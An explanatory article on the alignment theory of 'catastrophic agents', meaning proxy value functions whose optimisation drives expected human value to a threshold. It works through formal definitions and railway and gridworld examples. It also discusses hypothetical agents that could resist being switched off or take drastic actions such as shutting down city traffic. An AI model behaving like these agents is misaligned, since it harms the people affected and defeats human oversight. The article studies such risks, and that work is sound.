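# Catastrophic agents: when more optimisation power drives expected human value below a threshold

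## What problem do catastrophic agents pose?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human values. In alignment theory, a catastrophic agent is an AI system whose values differ from human ones in such a way that, as the system becomes more powerful, the expected value of the world to humans ends up at or below a stated threshold and stays there. Such an agent may agree with people about nearly every situation its developers could check, and differ only over a few outcomes that a weak agent would rarely bring about. It need not be hostile to people or deceive them. There is a small body of theoretical work on when this can happen, most of it from 2026.

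The models in this work share a setup. Developers want an agent to improve the world according to human values, which are represented by a value function that gives a number to every world state, meaning every complete way the world could be. The developers cannot write this function down, so they train the agent, which ends up with a value function of its own. Many current systems learn from people's rankings of several responses, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes what a system gets from such rankings as a partial encoding of human values. The agent's function must then pass an alignment test, which is a condition on how similar it is to the human function. Any function that passes is called a proxy for human values. The developers deploy an agent that passes, nobody changes its values afterwards, and its power grows, perhaps because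 it improves its own design.

The test in this story is idealised, since no one today can compare an AI system's values with human values across all possible states of the world. If a dangerous agent can pass even this test, passing a weaker, real one is less reassuring.

Because the future is uncertain, the models assign a probability to each world state. Expected value is the average of the states' values, weighted by these probabilities. Optimisation power measures how strongly the agent shifts probability towards the states it values. It ranges from zero upwards, and at zero the probabilities don't change.

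Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns needlessly and loses time, and 0 to the setting in which both trains turn and collide. The agent agrees about the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1. This agent passes a test that tolerates disagreement about one setting in four. That test is lenient for four settings, but twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a single disagreement among them is much easier to miss.

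Suppose that before the agent acts, the collision has a probability of 1 per cent and each of the other settings has a probability of 33 per cent. The agent changes these probabilities using the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each setting by e to the power k·g, where k is the optimisation power and g is the agent's value for that setting, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

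| Optimisation power (k) | Probability of a collision | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.90 |

At a power of 10, the agent has improved the railway and does almost as well as an agent with human values. Developers who looked only at average results up to that stage would have reason to be pleased. With more power and the same values, the agent makes a collision nearly certain. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls the general pattern proxy failure and finds it in ordinary institutions too. A university department that maximises its publication count may at first do more good research, but later publish many variations of one paper.

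### Where the worry comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave the best-known statement of the idea that a small error in values can lead to the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky supported this with examples of agents that lack just one part of human value. An agent without the human dislike of repetition might replay a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another might value the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they refer to anything, so it would have the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky was not quite sure this was possible.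 He wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters", but added that only some blows would have this effect.

Yudkowsky's essay contains no model. It states the conclusion and refers readers to a long series of earlier posts for the argument, so it doesn't specify which errors are fatal or how much optimisation makes them fatal. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) makes the more general claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The word "extreme" matters because when two sets of values are similar, moderate pursuit of one will often serve the other too, as happened with the agent at the junction when its power was low.

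Others doubt that values are fragile in the way Yudkowsky meant in *Value is Fragile*, which concerns agents that lack some part of human value. *On the fragility of values*, a later forum post, argues that the danger lies in defining the values in the first place, and that they are fairly robust once fully specified. An agent that maximised the sum of the complete human function and some foreign function could still produce a good world, provided that the human part had enough at stake. A reply in the same discussion points out that an outcome can be plentiful without anyone maximising it, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. This is a fair objection to the inference that whatever an agent does not value will disappear, but it gives little assurance, because whether a by-product appears depends on what the agent is doing for other reasons.

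A proxy can also be slightly wrong by including something extra, rather than leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent with this error, which resembles a saver who comes to value the money itself and never spends it. The agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is worth reaching only for what it leads to, or try for a terminal goal with a large reward M. After the terminal goal it must spend a very long time in a common state, so its average reward per step is low. The proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20. An agent that stays there collects M/20 at every step, which is a higher average than it could get any other way, so it never tries for the terminal goal.

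The second idea behind the theory is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern in 1997, and illustrates it with a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for rat tails, so the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

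Not every such failure is a catastrophe. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms, two of which help here. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the cases with the highest measure partly selects for lucky noise, so the result is disappointing compared with what the measure suggested, but still better than it would have been without selection. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into states unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a good guide to wind damage only below that limit.

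The railway agent is an extremal case. Its values track human values over three settings and reverse at the fourth, which it reaches as its power grows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as especially worrying because an optimiser's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. Long tails favour the strong form.

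Calling an agent catastrophic also requires a threshold that human value must not reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used an early version of this threshold in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They call a problem "u-costly" if any process that maximises the proxy must eventually bring human utility to u or lower. Their proxies leave out some things people care about, as when a recommendation system ranks posts by engagement and ignores the community's well-being. Winter Cross, Léo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino of Dovetail Research extended the idea to other kinds of proxy in a preprint released in July 2026 and revised in August. Under their definition, which later sections use, a value function is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends at or below the number η (eta) as optimisation power grows without limit, for every starting distribution and every way of optimising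 that meets a few conditions.

### What the models assume

All of this assumes that human values form a single utility function. The models need a settled answer to how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, but nobody has to believe that the world is worth exactly 0.66. As Neth explains, decision theorists usually treat a utility function as unique only up to a change of scale, so multiplying all values by a positive number or adding a constant changes nothing that matters. Where the goods are the well-being of different people, a settled answer requires solving the old problem of comparing one person's gains with another's. Neth sets that problem aside because proxy failure arises even if there is a correct way to make such tradeoffs. The function could instead represent the values of a single person or group, but then the same agent might be catastrophic for some people and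 not for others.

Even if the function exists, it may be impossible to find. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows perfectly how a person will act in every situation. To work out what the person values, the observer has to split the behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Any reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who eats cake every day may like cake and plan sensibly, dislike cake and always do the opposite of what would serve her, or want nothing and eat by habit.

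Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the explanation in which the person wants nothing is among the simplest, and the one in which both wants and planning are reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that do not come from observation. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. The result counts against any alignment test that relies on behaviour alone to identify a human value function, but not against the existence of such a function, since it concerns only what behaviour can reveal.

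Another objection is to the claim, by Silver and others, that maximising a single numerical reward can fully describe human preferences. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, which are usually Markovian, meaning that they depend on the present step and not on the history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the limits of such rewards for tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Cross and colleagues cite this paper as a challenge to the claim.

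The objection applies only partly to the theory of catastrophic agents. The theory's value functions apply to whole world states, and a state can be defined to include its history, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention for their own model. Attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate. Under expected value, a guaranteed 0.5 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 1, so people who would refuse that gamble with the future of the world need either a different scale of value or a decision rule other than expected value.

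The next assumption is that the agent's values stay fixed after training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human keep revising the proxy instead, and they show that in their model this can produce value for the human even under adversarial assumptions. Neth objects that people would have to measure everything they care about and how strongly each thing affects true value, and that people who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a modest version in which people let the agent optimise, stop it when things get worse, and try a better proxy. At the junction this would work if optimisation power grew slowly, because expected human value drops from 0.81 to 0.73 well before the collapse. It would fail if power jumped from 10 to 100, or if the agent did not let anyone switch it off. Cross and colleagues fear a runaway that comes without warning, which is a reason to study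 fixed values but doesn't show that they are realistic.

The last assumption, that the agent maximises, is perhaps the most disputed. Neth notes that it is controversial whether AI systems can be modelled as maximisers of a utility function, and avoids the debate. Carlsmith treats the claim that nearly all sophisticated agents will come to have such values as a substantive hypothesis, and finds the usual arguments from coherence too weak for high confidence. An agent might also care about how it acts, not only about outcomes. Cross and colleagues weaken the assumption somewhat, since their agent need not choose the best state at any finite level of power but must approach it in the limit. Their results do not apply to an agent that never does, which they treat as a reason to build other kinds of agent, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options.

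If we accept the assumptions, three questions remain. The first is how low human value must fall, and under what conditions, before an agent counts as catastrophic. The second is whether any guarantee that developers obtain before deployment can exclude such agents. The third is when developers would deploy a catastrophic agent, since Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous proxies exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one.

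## When is an agent's value function catastrophic?

The railway agent ruins the junction under the Boltzmann optimiser, which is only one way of optimising. A definition tied to a single formula would apply to few agents, so Cross and colleagues define an optimiser by its effects, whatever method it uses.

Let X be the set of world states, f the human value function and g the agent's value function. An optimiser is a rule Ω that takes an optimisation power k, a value function g and a starting distribution p over X, and produces a new distribution, Ωₖ(g, p). The starting distribution must give every state some probability. In what follows, Pₖ and Eₖ stand for probabilities and expected values under the new distribution. The rule must have four properties:

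1. With no power, nothing changes: Ω₀(g, p) = p.
2. The expected value of g never falls as power grows: if j < k, then Eⱼ[g] ≤ Eₖ[g].
3. For every number M below the supremum of g, Pₖ[g > M] tends to 1 as k grows without limit.
4. Eₖ[g] tends to the supremum of g as k grows without limit.

The supremum of g is the smallest number that no value of g exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that no value of g falls below. In a finite world, these are the highest and lowest values that g gives to any state.

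Property 2 excludes agents that get worse at reaching their own goals as they become stronger, even temporarily. Property 3 is more demanding because it assumes that a powerful enough agent can make it almost certain that the world ends up in a state about as good, by the agent's values, as any state in X. X should therefore contain only states that the agent could bring about. None of the four properties refers to f, so any effect on human value is a side effect.

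### Why the definition has both properties 3 and 4

A rule can have one of properties 3 and 4 without the other when g is unbounded above or below. Suppose there are states worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to the agent, without end. Let n be the power k rounded up to a whole number, and take a rule that puts probability 1/n on the state worth n² and the rest on the state worth 0. If the starting distribution has an expected value of at most 1, this rule has properties 1 and 2. Its expected value at power k is n, which grows without limit, so it also has property 4. But the agent has only a 1/n chance of reaching a state worth more than 0. As its power grows, it becomes almost certain to end up with nothing, so the rule lacks property 3.

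Some philosophers would not call this agent's behaviour a mistake. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends the view that any chance of a large enough value, however tiny, is better than a modest value for certain. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by paying for bednets, or fund research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that preferring the research is counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting such preferences is worse, partly because the ranking of two options would then have to depend on remote events that neither option affects. Cross and colleagues mention a rebuttal by Bottomley and Williamson and leave the dispute open. They do not need to settle it, because all their results concern bounded value functions.

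Property 4 is needed when g has no lower bound. Suppose the best state is worth 1 to the agent, and other states are worth −1, −2, −3 and so on. Consider a rule that, at power n, puts probability 1/(n + 1) on the state worth −n and the rest on the best state. The best state becomes almost certain as n grows, so the rule has property 3. But its expected value is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 1), which is 0 at every power above zero and never approaches 1. Cross and colleagues describe a similar rule whose expected value decreases indefinitely, but property 2 already forbids that. Property 4 further excludes rules whose expected value levels off below the value of the best state.

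When g is bounded in both directions, properties 3 and 4 are equivalent. Let g_max be the supremum of g and g_min the infimum, and take any M below g_max. Every state has a value either above M or of at least g_min, so

Eₖ[g] ≥ M · Pₖ[g > M] + g_min · Pₖ[g ≤ M].

If property 3 holds, the first probability tends to 1 and the second to 0, so the right-hand side tends to M. This is true for every M below g_max, and Eₖ[g] cannot exceed g_max, so Eₖ[g] tends to g_max, which is property 4.

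For the other direction, states with a value above M are worth at most g_max and the rest are worth at most M. This gives

Eₖ[g] ≤ M + (g_max − M) · Pₖ[g > M],

and rearranging it gives

Pₖ[g > M] ≥ (Eₖ[g] − M) / (g_max − M).

If property 4 holds, the fraction on the right tends to 1, and the probability also tends to 1, which is property 3. The first half of the proof requires a finite g_min, and the second requires a finite g_max.

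The last inequality also gives a useful bound at finite power. If the highest possible value is 1 and the agent has reached an expected value of 0.99, the states it values at 0.9 or less have a combined probability of at most 10 per cent.

### The Boltzmann optimiser

In symbols, the Boltzmann optimiser gives each state x of a finite world the probability

Ωₖ(g, p)(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y)),

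where the sum runs over all states y. It is easiest to understand by comparing two states. The odds of x against y at power k are the starting odds multiplied by e^(k·(g(x) − g(y))). If the agent values y less than x, then y loses ground exponentially, and in the limit only the states with the highest value keep any probability. This gives property 3. Property 2 holds because the rate at which Eₖ[g] changes as k grows is equal to the variance of g under the current distribution, which cannot be negative.

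A state gains probability while the agent values it above the current average, Eₖ[g], and loses probability once the average exceeds that value. The agent's second-best state can therefore become more likely at first and less likely later. No state's probability ever reaches zero.

A much cruder optimiser puts all the probability on one of the agent's best states as soon as k is above zero. It also has all four properties. This jump is unrealistic, but the proofs rely on it heavily.

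### The definition of an η-catastrophic value function

Cross and colleagues take a number η that is at least the infimum of f and less than its supremum. The agent's value function g is η-catastrophic for f if, for all starting distributions p and all optimisers Ω,

lim sup Eₖ[f] ≤ η as k → ∞.

If η is the infimum of f, then g is fully catastrophic.

The limit superior, written "lim sup", is the lowest level for which a quantity eventually stays below every higher level. An ordinary limit would not be enough, because expected human value may never settle. Suppose the railway agent gives a value of 1.0 to both the crash and the slow setting, which humans value at 0.4, and lower values to the other two outcomes. An optimiser could put all the probability on the crash when n is even and on the slow setting when n is odd. The agent is indifferent between them, so all four properties hold. Expected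 human value then alternates between 0 and 0.4 forever, so it has no limit, but its limit superior is 0.4. An agent counts as η-catastrophic only if the peaks in expected human value, and not just the dips, come down to η.

This complication disappears for a fully catastrophic function. Expected human value can't be lower than the infimum of f, so if its limit superior equals the infimum, it converges to the infimum in the ordinary sense. It need not reach the infimum at any finite power, because the Boltzmann optimiser always leaves some probability on the better settings.

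The phrase "for all starting distributions" means that whether an agent is catastrophic depends on its values, not on the situation in which it starts. Suppose the railway crash again starts with a probability of 1 per cent. The agent values it only 0.1 above the best setting, so the Boltzmann optimiser doesn't make a crash more likely than that setting until its power, k, passes about 35. If the crash starts with a probability of one in a million, k has to pass about 127, and each further thousandfold reduction adds about 69. Lowering the starting probability delays the crash but doesn't change where the agent ends up unless that probability is exactly zero, which the definition doesn't allow.

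The phrase "for all optimisers" is the strictest part of the definition. If human value ends up above η under even one optimiser, g is not η-catastrophic. In effect, g is η-catastrophic only if the developers could not get human value above η even by choosing how the agent optimises.

The limits on η keep the definition from becoming trivial. No value function could be η-catastrophic for an η below the infimum of f, since an average of human values can't be lower than all of them. If η were at or above the supremum of f, every value function would be η-catastrophic, including f itself.

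Within the allowed range, a smaller η is worse, because η is an upper bound on expected human value in the limit. A function that is 0.2-catastrophic is also 0.5-catastrophic, but the reverse need not be true. Regret is the gap between the best achievable human value and the value obtained, so in the limit it is at least the supremum of f minus η. This difference is the minimum regret, since human value may end up below η, though Cross and colleagues call it the maximum.

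"Catastrophic" is a technical label here. If the best state is worth 0.9 to humans, an agent that settles on a state worth 0.89 is 0.89-catastrophic, even though that state is only 0.01 below the best. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same label for a different quantity, where η is a degree of catastrophe from 0 to 1 and a larger η is worse.

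### A criterion for finite worlds

In a finite world, g is η-catastrophic exactly when every state that maximises g has a human value of at most η. This criterion is much simpler than the definition, which nobody could check directly because it covers every optimiser and every starting distribution.

Cross and colleagues prove one direction as a lemma. Suppose g is η-catastrophic, and let y be any state that maximises g. Consider the optimiser that puts all the probability on y whenever k is above zero. It has the required properties, because the expected value of g jumps to its maximum and stays there. Expected human value is f(y) for every k above zero, so its limit superior is also f(y). The definition of η-catastrophic covers all optimisers, so f(y) is at most η.

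For the other direction, suppose that every maximiser of g has a human value of at most η. If g is not constant, let M be the second-highest value that g takes. By property 3, the probability that g is above M tends to 1, and only the maximisers have values above M. So the combined probability of all the other states, which we can call rₖ, tends to 0. (If g is constant, every state is a maximiser and rₖ is 0 from the start.) The maximisers contribute at most η to expected human value, and the other states contribute at most f_max, the highest human value of any state. This means that

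Eₖ[f] ≤ η · (1 − rₖ) + f_max · rₖ = η + (f_max − η) · rₖ.

The right-hand side tends to η, whatever the optimiser and the starting distribution, so g is η-catastrophic.

The smallest η for which g is η-catastrophic is therefore the highest human value among the agent's favourite states. If one of those favourites is also the best state for humans, g is not η-catastrophic for any allowed η. How the agent values the other states makes no difference. An agent could agree with humans about a million of them and still be fully catastrophic because of its favourite, while an agent that ranks nearly every state backwards is not catastrophic if its favourite is also the best state for humans.

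The criterion also has the advantage that it does not depend on the scale of g. Doubling all the agent's values has the same effect on the Boltzmann optimiser as doubling k, so a power of 50 for one agent may correspond to a power of 100 for another, but the maximisers of g stay the same. The scale of f still matters, because η is measured on that scale.

The proof relies on a gap between the highest value of g and the second highest, and an infinite world need not have one. For example, a world could have states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where state n is worth 1 to humans and 1 − 1/n to the agent, and one further state that is worth 0 to humans and 1 to the agent. The agent's only favourite is the worst state for humans. Yet an optimiser can move all the probability ever further along the numbered states, starting far enough along to satisfy property 2. The expected value of g then tends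 to 1, as required, while human value stays at 1, so g isn't η-catastrophic for any η. For worlds with continuously many states, Cross and colleagues prevent this by requiring value functions to be continuous on a bounded region. Any state that the agent values almost as much as its favourites must then lie close to one of them.

### The railway agent

The original railway agent values the crash above every other state, and the crash has the lowest human value, so the agent is fully catastrophic by the criterion. The following figures are for the Boltzmann optimiser, with each of the four settings starting at a probability of 25 per cent.

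| Optimisation power (k) | Probability of the best setting | Probability of a crash | Expected agent value | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 28% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 32% | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The agent does better by its own values at every step. The best setting for humans becomes more likely at first, because the agent also values it above the average. It starts to become less likely when k is a little over 4 and the average reaches 0.9. Human value falls from the beginning here, whereas it rose at first when the crash started with a probability of only 1 per cent. The same value function can therefore look harmful from the outset or helpful for a long time, depending on the starting distribution, but the final outcome is the same.

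### What the strict definition leaves out

Suppose the agent now gives 1.0 to both the best setting and the crash, and agrees with humans about the other two. With a uniform start, the Boltzmann optimiser splits the probability equally between those two in the limit. Expected human value then tends to 0.45, half of what humans could have had, because the chance of a collision tends to one half.

Yet the agent is not η-catastrophic for any allowed η. Some optimisers choose the good setting every time, although others always choose the crash. The good setting has a human value of 0.9, so η would have to be at least 0.9, and the definition requires it to be lower. The Boltzmann optimiser keeps the starting odds between equally valued states, so its limit depends on the starting probabilities. If the crash starts at 1 per cent and the other settings at 33 per cent each, expected human value tends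 to 0.87.

Exact ties are normal for agents with simple goals. Suppose an agent cares only whether a parcel arrives by noon. It gives the same top value to every state in which the parcel arrives, whether the delivery was routine or the agent shut down a city's traffic to clear the road. The smallest η for this agent is the human value of the best of these states, which might be very high. Under the Boltzmann optimiser, expected human value tends to the average over states in which the parcel arrives, weighted by their starting probabilities, so the agent would be about as safe as ordinary deliveries are. An optimiser that prefers drastic methods could be far worse. The agent's values alone don't determine whether it is catastrophic, and the definition doesn't cover such cases.

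The definition is also very sensitive to small differences. If the tied railway agent valued the good setting at 0.999999 instead of 1.0, it would go from not being η-catastrophic for any η to being fully catastrophic. From a uniform start, the Boltzmann optimiser would need a power of about 4.6 million to raise the probability of a crash to 99 per cent. At a power of 100 the two agents would be practically indistinguishable. An agent that doesn't meet the definition can also do great harm at finite power. If it values the good setting at 1.0 and the crash at 0.99, it has a 38 per cent chance of a crash at a power of 50.

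A weaker definition would require only that *some* optimiser and *some* starting distribution bring human value down to η. In a finite world, this holds exactly when at least one of the agent's favourite states has a human value of at most η. The tied railway agent would then be fully catastrophic, and so would a parcel agent if the worst state of all were one in which the parcel arrives. This version seems more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, since developers are unlikely to know exactly how the agent will choose between outcomes it values equally.

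Cross and colleagues use the strict version mainly to show that dangerous agents can pass alignment tests, and it suits that purpose. If an agent that passes is catastrophic under every optimiser, a different method of optimising would not have avoided the problem. But the strictness makes it less reassuring when a test excludes all η-catastrophic functions. Cross and colleagues point out that a function that is not η-catastrophic can still take human value below its maximum, depending on the optimiser. For example, the tied railway agent could pass such a test and still cause a crash.

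## How low must human value fall to count as a catastrophe?

Cross and colleagues' definition leaves η open, so anyone who applies it has to pick a number. Marklund and colleagues try to supply a principled one by looking for reference values, which are outcomes to compare an agent's results with.

### Measuring from the best or the worst case

Theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how far its expected value falls short of the best-case value. The best-case value is the expected value that an agent would obtain if it knew human preferences and how the world works, and acted on that knowledge as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues object that an agent can fall far short of the best case and still do good. A medical system that cured half of all diseases would have a large regret if it could have cured them all. Regret also grows as the best-case value rises. If a perfect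 agent could make the world a hundred times better, an agent that leaves the world alone has an enormous regret, although nobody has lost anything.

The worst-case value is the human value that an equally well-informed agent would produce if it tried to make things as bad as possible. Cross and colleagues use this kind of threshold for full catastrophe, which requires human value to fall to that of the worst state. Marklund and colleagues think this misdescribes the danger, because the usual fear is that an agent will do terrible harm as a by-product of some other goal, not that it will seek out whatever people hate most. They compare this with people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but a much milder one than if people had set out to torture them. A threshold at the worst case would therefore miss most of the outcomes that worry researchers.

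### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the world moves from state to state, and a reward function gives each state a number that reflects the preferences of the agent's designer. A whole course of events is called a trajectory. Its value is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

value = r(s₁) + γ · r(s₂) + γ² · r(s₃) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1.

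The baseline value is the expected value of the trajectory that follows if the designer deploys no agent, including whatever people would do for themselves. An agent that performs below the baseline has done harm, so Marklund and colleagues require any catastrophe to lie below it. But a robot that knocks over a vase also performs below the baseline, so they need a second, lower threshold to separate catastrophes from minor accidents.

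They call this second point the orthogonal value, which is the expected value of a trajectory that carries no information about human preferences. The ordinary course of events carries a lot of such information, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves and will continue to. Evolution has also fitted human needs to conditions on Earth, which is why people want the oxygen that the air contains. Without this information, the world would be about as good for people as an arbitrary arrangement of matter.

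Formally, the orthogonal trajectory is statistically independent of the reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can compute. The trajectory doesn't have to start from the present state of the world, so the orthogonal value is a point of comparison that an agent may not be able to bring about.

Let V be the agent's performance, meaning the expected value it obtains. For any d from 0 to 1, performance is catastrophic to degree d if

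V ≤ d · (orthogonal value) + (1 − d) · (baseline value).

In other words, the agent has destroyed at least a fraction d of the difference between the two reference values. At d = 0 the threshold is the baseline, and at d = 1 it is the orthogonal value. The formula makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases, though it wouldn't in a world where human activity tended to make things worse by human standards.

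Marklund and colleagues write η for the d in this formula, so a larger η is worse in their notation. In the definition of Cross and colleagues, a smaller η is worse. Performance that is catastrophic to degree 0.8 in the first sense is therefore dire, but a value function at the junction that is 0.8-catastrophic in the second sense may only delay a train.

To compare the measures, suppose the best case is worth 100, the baseline 50, the orthogonal value 0 and the worst case −900. The fourth column gives normalised regret, which some theorists use. It is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst cases.

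| Outcome | Value | Regret | Normalised regret | Largest degree d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent helps | 60 | 40 | 4% | none |
| The agent does minor harm | 49 | 51 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Half of the difference is lost | 25 | 75 | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| All of the difference is lost | 0 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| The agent is malicious and succeeds | −900 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

Regret doesn't show that the first agent helped and the second did harm. Normalised regret is small even when everything people have built is lost, because the worst case is so much worse. The degree formula handles both cases better, but it is capped at 1, so the last two outcomes get the same score. The cap matters little in a theory about agents that aren't malicious, but it makes the formula unsuitable for comparing outcomes worse than an arbitrary world.

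### The gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference values for a toy world, a square grid of 48 by 48 positions whose opposite edges join up. The state of the world is a single position. One position, the "seek" state, is the most desirable, and another, the "avoid" state, is the least desirable. Chance places both of them. The reward at a position is

e^(−a²/50) − e^(−b²/50),

where a is the number of steps to the seek state and b the number of steps to the avoid state. If the two are far apart, the reward is close to 1 at the first, close to −1 at the second and close to 0 in most other places.

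In the model, past human activity has brought the world fairly near the seek state. The model draws a radius that averages 9.6 steps and picks the starting position at random from within it. If the designer deploys no agent, human activity has a 0.8 probability of moving the world one step closer to the seek state at each time step; otherwise the world stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

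The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is what the starting position would yield if nothing ever changed and 3.7 comes from later improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0. A trajectory that carries no information about the two special states is as likely to be near one as near the other, so its expected reward is 0 at every step. This holds for every such trajectory, whether simple or complex.

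Performance is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it is 3.9 or less, and to degree 0.9 if it is 0.78 or less. An agent that freezes the world in its starting position obtains 4.1, which makes it catastrophic to degree 0.47, although nothing is worse than on the day of its deployment. The loss consists entirely of progress that people would have made. This result makes sense if a permanent halt to human progress counts as a disaster. Reserving the word "catastrophe" for the loss of what people already have would require a baseline that stays at the present state.

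### The Minecraft argument

Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would call a marker wandering around a grid a disaster. They use Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, to argue that a fall from the baseline to the orthogonal value should count as one. Their version of the game's world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, including air. The designer has an ideal city in mind and is afraid of spiders, so the worst possible world is a city in which every structure looks like a giant spider. A human player has been building for a long time when the designer considers adding an agent.

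The argument begins with the uniform distribution, which makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely. In Python it takes only 12 symbols, `1/440**10**9`, not counting the opening and closing code that all the programs share, so the simplest distribution takes at most 12. A distribution that made parks, fine buildings or spider buildings likely would have to describe them, and 12 symbols are almost certainly too few for that. The simplest distribution therefore gives the designer neither a city nor spider buildings, but something like a jumble of blocks or empty air. This puts the orthogonal value far below the baseline and far above the worst case, as Marklund and colleagues intend.

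The argument is informal, and it depends on the language used for descriptions. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description of any state. The simplest distribution might then make the ideal city certain. This would put the orthogonal value above the baseline and make the formula meaningless. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect the argument to work in every language in common use.

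They also prove a theorem that gives the argument some support. If a language has s different symbols, and a state's shortest description is n symbols longer than a distribution's program plus an overhead, the distribution gives that state a probability of at most 1/sⁿ. With 100 symbols and a difference of 10, this is one in 10²⁰. But both the complexity of each state and a constant in the overhead depend on the language. The theorem shows that simple distributions rarely produce complex states, but not that good cities are complex. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states are seldom desirable.

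In practice, the choice between ordinary languages probably matters little. One language might favour the jumble and another the empty air, but the difference in value between them is tiny compared with the loss of a city.

### Can η be set at the baseline?

Marklund and colleagues criticise Cross and colleagues' threshold, η, because it has no connection to any reference value, except for full catastrophe, which uses the worst case. This is true of the definition as it stands, but its users can choose η, and they could set it to the baseline, which is the average human value under the starting distribution. An optimiser with no power leaves that distribution unchanged, so the baseline is what people can expect without the agent. It always lies in the permitted range if some states are better than others, because every state has a nonzero probability.

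At the junction where a collision starts with a probability of 1 per cent, the baseline is 0.66. A value function that is η-catastrophic for η = 0.66 leaves people no better off in the limit than they would have been without the agent. A user who also knows the orthogonal value can represent any degree d on the scale by setting η to d times the orthogonal value plus (1 − d) times the baseline. This largely answers the criticism as it applies to the threshold.

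The fit is imperfect because the definition covers every starting distribution, and each has its own baseline. Suppose an agent's favourite is the slow setting, which is worth 0.4 to humans. It does harm if the baseline is 0.66. But if a collision starts at 70 per cent and the other settings at 10 per cent each, the baseline is only 0.2, and the same agent leaves people much better off. Whether it does harm therefore depends on the starting distribution as well as the agent's values, which alone determine whether it is 0.4-catastrophic.

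A bigger difference is what the two definitions evaluate. Cross and colleagues take one value function and ask what happens as its power grows without limit. Marklund and colleagues evaluate the expected performance of a design process, at whatever level of power its agents have. They average over the agents the process might produce, the ways the world might work and the preferences the designer might turn out to have. They include preferences because of what they call specification uncertainty. Even designers who could eventually write down exactly what they want do not know, before they start, what the specification will contain.

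Expected performance can stay high even if a design process occasionally produces a disastrous agent. With the values in the table, a process might usually produce an agent worth 60 but sometimes produce one that reduces the world to the orthogonal value of 0. Its expected performance stays above the baseline of 50 as long as the second kind appears less than one time in six, so a process that ruins the world one time in ten would not be catastrophic to any degree. Under the definition of Cross and colleagues, each ruinous agent could still have a catastrophic value function, however rarely the process produced one. Developers concerned about ruin would need to know its probability as well as the average.

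### How the threshold developed

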